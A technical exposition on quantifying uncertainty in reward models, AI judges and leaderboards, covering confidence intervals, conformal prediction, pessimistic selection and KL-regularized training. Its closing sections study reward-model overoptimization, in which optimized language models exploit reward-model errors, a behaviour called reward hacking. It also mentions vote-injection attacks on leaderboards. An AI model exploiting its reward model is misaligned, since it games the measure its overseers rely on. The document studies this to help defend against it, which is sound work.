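A developer can put an error bar on a finished reward model's accuracy without retraining it or knowing any true rewards. Each test comparison counts as 1 if the model orders it correctly and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy is the average. Because the model stays fixed during the test, accuracy is the only number to estimate, and the central limit theorem applies however many weights the network has.

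Suppose a reward model orders 2,700 of 3,000 independent comparisons correctly. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{3{,}000}} = 0.0055,$$

so the 95% interval is 90%, give or take 1.1 percentage points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this standard error with every benchmark score. Miller treats the test questions as random draws from a larger population, so the interval describes only accuracy on that population, not the quality of an answer chosen because the reward model scored it highly. Accuracy here also means only that the model agrees with the labels.

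When two reward models take the same test, Miller advises computing the standard error from the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose a second model gets 89% of the same 3,000 comparisons right. Only the first model is right on 75 comparisons, and only the second is right on 45. The paired interval for the first model's lead is 0.3 to 1.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives −0.6 to 2.6 points, which includes zero and so fails to detect the difference.

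### Related comparisons and small test sets

Test comparisons are often related. If a benchmark has 500 prompts with four answers each and uses all six pairs per prompt, it has 3,000 comparisons but only 500 independent groups. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

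where $s_i$ is the result on comparison $i$, $\bar s$ is the average and $c$ runs over the groups. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the margin in the first example grows from 1.1 to 1.5 points. If they always agree, it grows to 2.6. On three language-model benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the ordinary ones.

Reward models that write out a judgement add another source of randomness, because they can reach different verdicts on the same comparison. A developer can reduce this randomness by averaging several judgements per comparison. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two judgements cuts the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but more judgements can never cut it by more than two thirds. Each comparison still counts as one data point, however many judgements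 the developer collects.

The normal approximation fails on small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks with known accuracies and found that 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is worse for accurate models. If a reward model's true accuracy is 90% and the test has 30 comparisons, the interval contains the true accuracy 81% of the time. In 18% of such tests the model makes at most one mistake, which makes the estimated standard error too small. If it makes none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

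The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the estimate. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. In the example with 30 comparisons, its coverage is 97%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one with a uniform prior. The main simulations favored the Bayesian intervals because they drew the true accuracies from the same prior, but these intervals generally did at least as well as normal intervals with other distributions too. For small benchmarks with groups of related questions, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

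Bowyer and colleagues also warn against using a benchmark's total size to justify the normal approximation when the benchmark consists of small sub-tasks. How much this matters depends on how the benchmark combines the sub-task scores. Suppose a reward model gets 90% on one subset of 2,900 comparisons and 90% on another of 100, and the benchmark averages the two scores equally. The margin of error is 3.0 points, compared with 1.1 if all 3,000 comparisons counted equally, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small subset, which counts for half of the score.

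### Choosing a model on the test set

The formula assumes that the developer fixed the model before seeing the test results. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and reports the one that does best on the 3,000 comparisons. If their errors are independent, the reported version scores 91.0% on average, a bias of one point, and its 95% interval excludes the true accuracy 40% of the time. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same comparisons, which makes the bias smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the bias would be about half a point.

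The simplest remedy is to test the winning model on new comparisons. Otherwise, the developer can use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all 20 contain their true values with 95% probability. Using a multiplier of 3.02 instead of 1.96 is enough to achieve this, and widens the margin to 1.7 points.

Contamination, meaning that test comparisons were also in the training data, is harder to correct. If a model's true accuracy is 80% but it has memorised a tenth of the test, it will score about 82%. With 3,000 comparisons, the interval is 80.6% to 83.4%, which excludes the true accuracy. A larger test with the same contamination would only narrow the interval around 82%.

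### Leaderboards with a fixed list of models

Classical theory also works well for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two language models. Fang and colleagues explain that this use of the Bradley-Terry model gives each language model one score for all prompts, so a leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million votes has a dimension ratio of 0.00008.

Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that these scores are approximately normal when every pair of competitors meets. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, extended the result to leaderboards where most pairs never meet. They show that the error in one model's score is approximately

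$$\hat\theta - \theta \approx \frac{\sum (y - p)}{\sum p(1-p)}.$$

The sums run over that model's votes, $y$ is 1 if it won and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is its true probability of winning. The numerator is the number of wins minus the expected number, and the denominator is the Fisher information the votes would carry if all the other scores were known. The standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}$. With 26,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of 0.012, which corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points in its probability of beating one of them.

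This theorem lets the number of scores grow without limit, but the ratio of scores to votes must still go to zero. The average number of opponents per model must grow faster than the 3/2 power of the logarithm of the number of models. The gap between the best and worst models' scores must stay bounded, and no pair can be vastly more likely to be compared than another. The theorem also assumes that votes are independent and that the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

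### Removing a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every subset would take too long, so they use a first-order approximation to estimate each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores. They then remove the most influential votes and refit the scores exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, although the method can miss some.

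| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI votes | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI votes | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the first row, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moves it above GPT-4-0125-preview. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions.

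The first row does not contradict the normality theorem. A model with 4,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of 0.032 on its score. By the formula above, removing one loss to a much weaker opponent raises that score by at most 0.001. A lead that disappears when two such votes are removed is far smaller than the standard error, so a confidence interval for the lead would already include zero.

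A statistically significant lead can also depend on a small share of the votes. If two models have 4,000 votes each, a barely significant lead is 0.088, and removing about 175 well-chosen votes, or 2% of their votes, would erase it. With 100 times as many votes, a barely significant lead would depend on only 0.2% of them. This fits another result from Huang and colleagues, who found leaderboards where bootstrap intervals identified a single top model, but removing a small fraction of votes meant it no longer led alone.

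The same applies to accuracy. The first reward model's lead of 75 to 45 was statistically significant, but removing 31 comparisons that only it got right would reverse the order. Confidence intervals measure the error from random sampling, while the removal test checks whether a conclusion depends on a few votes that could be careless or malicious. Such votes are a realistic concern for public leaderboards. Huang and colleagues cite an attack in which a few hundred added votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top ranks.

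### Split conformal prediction

An interval for average accuracy does not give a range for the next rating or label. Split conformal prediction, the method behind the rating intervals of Pan and colleagues, does. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply it to ratings by AI judges, which are language models that evaluate answers. The basic algorithm has four steps:

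1. Set aside $n$ answers with known ratings that played no part in training.
2. For each one, compute the error $|y_i - \hat y_i|$ between the known rating and the model's prediction.
3. Sort the errors and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a 95% interval, $\alpha = 0.05$.
4. For a new answer with prediction $\hat y$, report $\hat y \pm \hat q$.

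If the new answer is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(|y - \hat y| \le \hat q\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper bound also requires that no two errors are equal. The lower bound holds because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it is among the smallest $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee holds for finite $n$ and even for a badly wrong model, though large errors make the interval wide. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration answers, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors.

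The 95% probability is an average over calibration sets. One developer's coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2 points with 99 calibration answers and by about 0.7 points with 999.

### Ratings, labels and hidden rewards

Step 2 requires that we know the quantity of interest for the calibration answers. We know the ratings and preference labels, but not the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. A conformal interval for a rating must therefore allow for the raters' noise. If raters' scores vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval extends about 2 points each way, even for a model that predicts the true quality exactly.

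For a preference label, the result is a set that contains answer A, answer B or both. Suppose the true probability that A wins is 70% for every pair, and the model predicts exactly that. The set {A} would contain the label only 70% of the time, so a 90% guarantee requires {A, B} for every pair. That set meets the guarantee but doesn't help choose between the answers, even though the model's reward difference is exactly right.

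The guarantee also doesn't hold for each prompt separately. Suppose prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on easy prompts, which make up 80% of prompts, and 2 on hard ones. An interval of ±2.3 then has 95% coverage overall, but almost 100% on easy prompts and 75% on hard ones. A developer who can identify hard prompts in advance can calibrate them separately. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every prompt and keep the intervals narrow enough to be useful. Pan and colleagues let the width vary between answers, which helps if the model can predict where its errors will be large.

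Conformal prediction can cover a probability if the developer can measure it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies a one-sided version to process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will end correctly. Completing the solution many times gives an estimate of that chance to calibrate against. The calibrated model gives a lower bound on the chance, which determines how many solutions to generate. If the bound is 30%, nine independent attempts give at least a 95% chance that one is correct. If the bound holds 90% of the time, the overall guarantee is $0.95 \times 0.90$, or about 86%.

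### Conformal methods for AI judges

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods with a 90% target, each on 30 random splits of the data. On 1,600 rated summaries, most methods had coverage close to 90%. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, results were much worse. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method covered only 69% to 79% of the ratings. Another covered 95% to 97%, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they excluded very little of the scale.

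They suggest that the small calibration sets may explain the low coverage, but small sets make coverage more variable without lowering its average. Random splits also make the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so average coverage of 69% suggests that some step departed from the algorithm, for example by using the same examples to fit and calibrate the intervals. Rounding the ends of the intervals outward to possible ratings brought most results close to 90% or above.

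In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) combines the intervals of several AI judges by taking a weighted average of their endpoints. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee of its own, so Liu widens or narrows it with a second calibration on separate data. This step uses 10% of each dataset, or about 20 examples for the reasoning tasks. With so few examples, the coverage of a 90% interval typically varies by about 6 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

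Other methods let a judge abstain. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) treats the set {A, B} as a request for a human decision. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the error rate among the judgements that the judge makes. It shows the judge each pair in both orders, averages the two probabilities, and treats results near 50% as uncertain. It then chooses the largest uncertainty threshold at which the $n$ accepted judgements in the calibration data contain at most $\alpha n - 1$ errors, where $\alpha$ is the error limit. With a 10% limit and 500 accepted judgements, that allows 49 errors. In tests on RewardBench, MT-bench and Chatbot Arena, the average error rate with this limit was 9.7% to 9.9%.

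Exchangeability alone does not guarantee the limit, although Badshah and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its uncertainty scores are unrelated to its errors. In 11% of calibration sets ($0.8^{10}$), the ten judgements with the lowest uncertainty are all correct, which satisfies the rule. The judge then accepts some new judgements, 20% of which are wrong. The guarantee in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control* also requires the loss to change in only one direction as the threshold rises, but the error rate among accepted judgements can both rise and fall.

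A related assumption, that more confident judgements are less often wrong, becomes less reliable when a judge picks from several answers instead of two. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds that existing guarantees no longer hold in this setting. It proposes using conformal prediction to make a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people prefer. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains.

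## Selecting and training answers against an estimated reward

An error bar on a reward model's accuracy applies to answer pairs chosen without regard to their scores, but best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour answers whose rewards the model overestimates.

### Why the winner's interval fails

In the earlier example with 16 equally good answers, the 95% interval for the highest-scoring answer missed its true reward about a third of the time. With 128 such answers, it misses with probability $1 - 0.975^{128} = 0.96$, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above the true reward.

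The problem is smaller when the answers differ in quality. Suppose the true rewards and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then expected to be about 3.7 points above the mean, but half of that gap is error, and the interval for the selected answer misses the true reward about 43% of the time. A developer who knew both distributions could halve each score's distance from the mean and compute a Bayesian interval, which would keep its 95% coverage after selection, but developers rarely know how much of the spread in scores is error.

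Otherwise, the developer can use simultaneous 95% intervals, whose width depends on how many answers the developer could end up choosing.

| The intervals must hold for | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One answer named in advance | 1.96 |
| 128 answers to one prompt | 3.55 |
| 128 answers to each of 805 prompts | 5.03 |
| Every possible answer, 2,048 features | 46 |
| Every possible answer, 8,192 features | 92 |

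The second and third rows split the 5% error probability equally among the answers, which works no matter how the errors are correlated. The answers must not depend on the reward model's errors. This condition holds if the language model that writes them was not trained against that reward model.

The last two rows are for a reward head on frozen features, where every error comes from the same weights. Measured in standard errors, the squared error of any answer's reward is at most $n(\hat w - w^*)^\top I (\hat w - w^*)$. In the classical limit, this quantity has a chi-square distribution with 2,048 degrees of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 2,154, so with 95% probability no answer's reward is off by more than about 46 standard errors, the square root of 2,154. An answer reaches this bound only if its features line up with the error in the weights. Random sampling would practically never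 produce such an answer, but training against the reward pushes a language model toward such answers.

### Pessimistic best-of-N

Liu, Lu and Sun propose choosing the answer whose interval has the highest lower end, instead of the answer with the highest estimate. Let $L(a)$ be the lower end for answer $a$, $a^*$ the truly best candidate and $\hat a$ the chosen one. The loss from choosing $\hat a$ is

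$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) = \big[r(a^*) - L(a^*)\big] + \big[L(a^*) - L(\hat a)\big] + \big[L(\hat a) - r(\hat a)\big].$$

The second bracket cannot be positive, because the chosen answer has the highest lower end. The third cannot be positive if the chosen answer's lower end is below its true reward. The loss is then at most the first bracket, which depends only on the uncertainty about the best answer. But an ordinary 95% interval is not enough for the third bracket, because the estimates themselves determined which answer was chosen.

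Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta-1/n$, the average loss is at most

$$\frac{3\,q\,\big\lVert \tilde I^{-1/2}\, E[h^*] \big\rVert}{\sqrt n},$$

where $h^*$ is the feature vector of the best answer and $q$ is the multiplier for an interval with error probability $\alpha$. The formula looks as if $q$ could be 1.96. However, the proof needs a confidence set that contains the whole weight vector, and it shows only that some $\alpha$ gives one. It notes that $q$ can be any positive number and picks one that is large enough. The paper says that this $\alpha$ depends on $\delta$ and the numbers of features. With 2,048 reward features and $\delta = 0.05$, $q$ must be about 46, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-470}$. With a multiplier of 1.96, the set would contain the true weights 72% of the time for three features and practically never for 2,048.

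The paper does not state which level its best-of-N experiment used. The experiment just before it, which compared zephyr and dolly, used $\alpha = 0.05$. If the best-of-N experiment used the same level, the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem requires a multiplier of 46, which would make the method useless. The intervals printed for zephyr and dolly imply a standard error of about 0.42 for a single answer's reward, so the penalty would be 19 points, compared with 0.8 for a multiplier of 1.96. The four printed rewards range only from −0.1 to 1.4, so the rule would pick the answer with the smallest standard error, almost regardless of its estimated reward. A multiplier of 3.55 would be enough for 128 candidates, with a penalty of 1.5 points.

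Pessimism also helps only if the standard errors differ between answers. If they are equal, the rule subtracts the same amount from every score and chooses the same answer as ordinary best-of-N. These differences can also be artificial. In the earlier example with tone scores from −2 to 2, the warm answer A and the curt answer C each cite one source and have the same standard error. Adding 5 to every tone score doesn't change any preference, but it makes A's penalty 0.77 points larger than C's. The rule therefore shifts towards C. Measuring features relative to a reference answer would avoid this, although the penalties would then depend on the reference.

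### What the best-of-N experiment found

Liu, Lu and Sun generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They selected answers with their reward head and scored those answers with a gold reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. They tested ordinary best-of-N and three versions with an extra penalty, each with and without pessimism, for five values of N. Pessimism gave a higher gold score in 17 of the 20 comparisons.

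The next table shows results for ordinary best-of-N and for the highest-scoring version, which penalises answers that stray from what the language model typically writes.

| N | Ordinary | Pessimistic | With distance penalty | Distance penalty and pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
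| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

The paper's table has no error bars. If the 20 comparisons were independent and pessimism had no effect, 17 or more wins would occur only 0.13% of the time. But the comparisons share the same prompts, answer pool and trained reward head, so the evidence is much weaker than that. A paired standard error across the 805 prompts would show whether the gains are larger than the variation between prompts, but testing whether they depend on this particular set of weights would require retraining the head on new comparison data.

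The gains are also small. Without the distance penalty, the gold score peaks at N = 40 and then falls by 50.5 points as N rises to 128. With pessimism it falls by 50.1 points, so pessimism hardly reduces the harm from selecting among too many answers. At N = 128, pessimism adds 5 points to the ordinary score, while the distance penalty adds 98. Even a rule that only penalises short answers adds 27 to 56 points, depending on N. Part of that gain may come from the gold model's bias towards longer answers, so a higher gold score does not necessarily mean a better answer.

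### Pessimism for a whole policy

A policy is a rule for choosing answers, such as a trained language model. Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism to a policy's average reward. They compute the lowest average that is consistent with a confidence set for the weights, and choose the policy for which this lower bound is highest. If the true reward is linear in $d$ known features, the average loss compared with the best policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

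$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\Big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(E[h^*] - v\big)\Big\rVert .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta h \Delta h^\top$ over the comparisons, $v$ is a reference vector, $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large rewards can be. The full version adds a small penalty that makes $\Sigma$ invertible. The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the features of good answers, which is different from the coverage of an interval. The comparisons do not need to cover bad answers, because pessimism avoids answers about which little is known.

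Zhu and colleagues also prove that ordinary maximum likelihood can fail where pessimism succeeds. In their example with four answers, choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the loss with pessimism shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For a simpler example, suppose annotators compare two equally good answers, A and B, thousands of times, but compare a third answer, C, only once, with B. C has a 30% chance of winning. If it wins, its estimated reward rises as far as the model allows, and the developer chooses C and loses 0.85 points of reward. The average loss is 0.25, and more comparisons between A and B will not reduce it. With pessimism, the developer would reject C because its reward is so uncertain.

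The guarantee is weak for a head with thousands of features. With 2,048 features and 33,845 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.25. When the best answer to a single prompt differs from the reference about as much as two compared answers typically do, the coverage factor is about $\sqrt{2{,}048} \approx 45$. If the assumptions limit rewards to between −2 and 2, $1/\gamma$ is about 9.5. The bound is then about $106C$, although no policy could lose more than 4. A better analysis could improve the constants, but Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ or the dependence on coverage.

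Their bound averages the features of the best answers over prompts, then takes the length of the resulting vector. This is valid because they compute one lower bound for the policy's average reward. Liu, Lu and Sun's theorem has the same form, but their method computes a separate lower bound for each answer. Their proof bounds the loss on each prompt by the length of that prompt's vector, and the average of these lengths is at least the length of the average vector. The bound stated in their theorem can therefore be smaller than the proof supports. For example, if two equally common prompts had best answers with opposite features, the stated bound would be zero whatever the error in the weights.

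Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly for a neural network. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model can serve the same purpose.

### When a penalty for moving away is enough

That penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers is from the original model's. If the penalty has weight $1/\eta$, the best policy is

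$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a developer can put the maximum likelihood estimate straight into this formula, without any pessimism. They call this greedy sampling, though the policy still gives every answer some probability.

This is because the policy changes smoothly with the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply or divide an answer's probability by at most $e^\eta$, so one overestimated answer cannot dominate the policy's output. Small errors in the reward then cause a loss of approximately $\eta/2$ times their variance. With $\eta = 1$ and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss is 0.005, and halving the errors cuts it to a quarter. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$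 therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

This is consistent with the result of Zhu and colleagues, who measure only the loss in reward. Wu and colleagues include the KL penalty in the goal, so a policy can be nearly optimal by their measure because it stays close to the original model. Their guarantee also becomes much weaker as the penalty gets smaller. The table shows how many comparisons their theorem requires for a loss of 0.01 with 95% probability, if the true reward is one of a million candidate functions and the data cover the original model's answers perfectly.

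| KL weight $1/\eta$ | Largest change in an answer's probability | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 200,000 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 3 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 130 trillion |

The theorem assumes that one of the candidate functions is exactly right. It also defines coverage by how often each answer appears in the dataset. Taken literally, this definition makes the requirement infinite for a language model, because any dataset lacks nearly all of the model's possible answers. Defining coverage by the probabilities with which the developer sampled the answers would avoid this. Wu and colleagues' experiments used six possible answers, linear models and data that arrived during training. Greedy sampling did slightly worse there than methods that deliberately explore uncertain answers, but its losses grew at a similar rate.

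### Overoptimization

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail once a developer optimizes against it. Suppose it scores 99.9% of a language model's answers correctly and overestimates the remaining 0.1%, which are bad, by 10 points. The average error is 0.01 points, and accuracy on random pairs falls by at most about 0.2 percentage points, too little to detect with 3,000 test comparisons. If the 10-point error is larger than any difference in quality between answers, choosing the highest-scoring of 128 answers yields a bad one 12% of the time, and choosing from 8,192 almost always does. If the other answers have equal scores, training with a KL weight of 1 raises the share of bad answers from 0.1% to 96%. If scores were limited to between 0 and 1, that share would be at most 0.3%, which shows how much Wu and colleagues' guarantee depends on bounded rewards.

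Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a gold reward model. As they optimized against a reward model trained on the gold model's labels, the gold score first rose and then fell. Best-of-N reached both stages at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

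$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. According to this formula, the whole improvement is gone once the KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

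In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and stopping early worked about as well. The penalty seems to have helped by limiting how far the policy moved, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument about bounded changes.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data, using newer models. They labeled up to 300,000 comparisons with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then used these reward models to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

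Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds even with a perfect reward model. Best-of-128 has a KL divergence of at most 3.86, which limits the gain to $2.8\sigma$, and always picking the truly best of 128 answers would gain about $2.6\sigma$. The second limit arises because comparisons provide information only about the answers in them.

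In the experiments, the highest gold score over all values of N grew approximately as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model, but growth was slow in either case. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, whereas a classical standard error would shrink by a factor of 22. More data can therefore greatly narrow the interval for a typical answer while only modestly improving the selected answers.

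Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the allowed KL divergence in line with $\log(\rho M)$, which for best-of-N means raising N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But $\rho$ is hard to measure for real prompts. They also used the gold model to locate each peak on the evaluation prompts themselves, so a developer without such a model would stop at a less favourable point.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards

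Many developers try to prevent overoptimization by lowering the scores of answers with uncertain rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a formula for doing this when training with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight $\tau$ and the uncertain reward $r$ has some probability distribution, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

For the earlier ensemble with scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.8, the result is 2.15 if $\tau = 1$, 1.94 if $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.82 if $\tau = 0.01$. The result approaches the mean score as $\tau$ grows and the lowest score as $\tau$ shrinks. Developers already used both the mean and the minimum as rules. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $u$, the formula subtracts $u^2/(2\tau)$ from their mean.

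The size of the uncertainty estimate therefore matters, although it did not when developers used an ensemble only to choose which comparisons to label. If the ensemble's spread is half the true standard error, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Errors that all members share add nothing to the penalty, so an optimizer can still move towards answers that every member overrates.

Experiments with ensembles are consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues showed in *Helping or Herding?* that pretraining causes shared errors, and they conclude in the paper's subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

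Newer work has not settled how much a penalty helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a learned measure of uncertainty from each answer's score before selecting the best of N answers. It trains this measure only on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and also tests it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The tests beyond GSM8K are useful because developers need the penalty most for answers unlike the training data.

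*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models first trained more conservatively on fixed data later exploited the reward model more when training continued on their own new answers. The second stage maximised the average score of an ensemble and soon produced answers that some members overrated and others did not. The ensemble's disagreement could have been used to flag these answers, but the training objective did not penalise it. The result is therefore a warning about following conservative training with a stage that has no uncertainty penalty, and it is not evidence against uncertainty penalties in general.

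Such results are difficult to compare because, as *RewardUQ* points out, most studies adopt one uncertainty method without evaluating it systematically. A more informative experiment would record the gold reward of each selected answer and count how often it falls below the method's lower bound. Repeating this for larger N and at several stages of training would show when the bound stops protecting against overestimated rewards.
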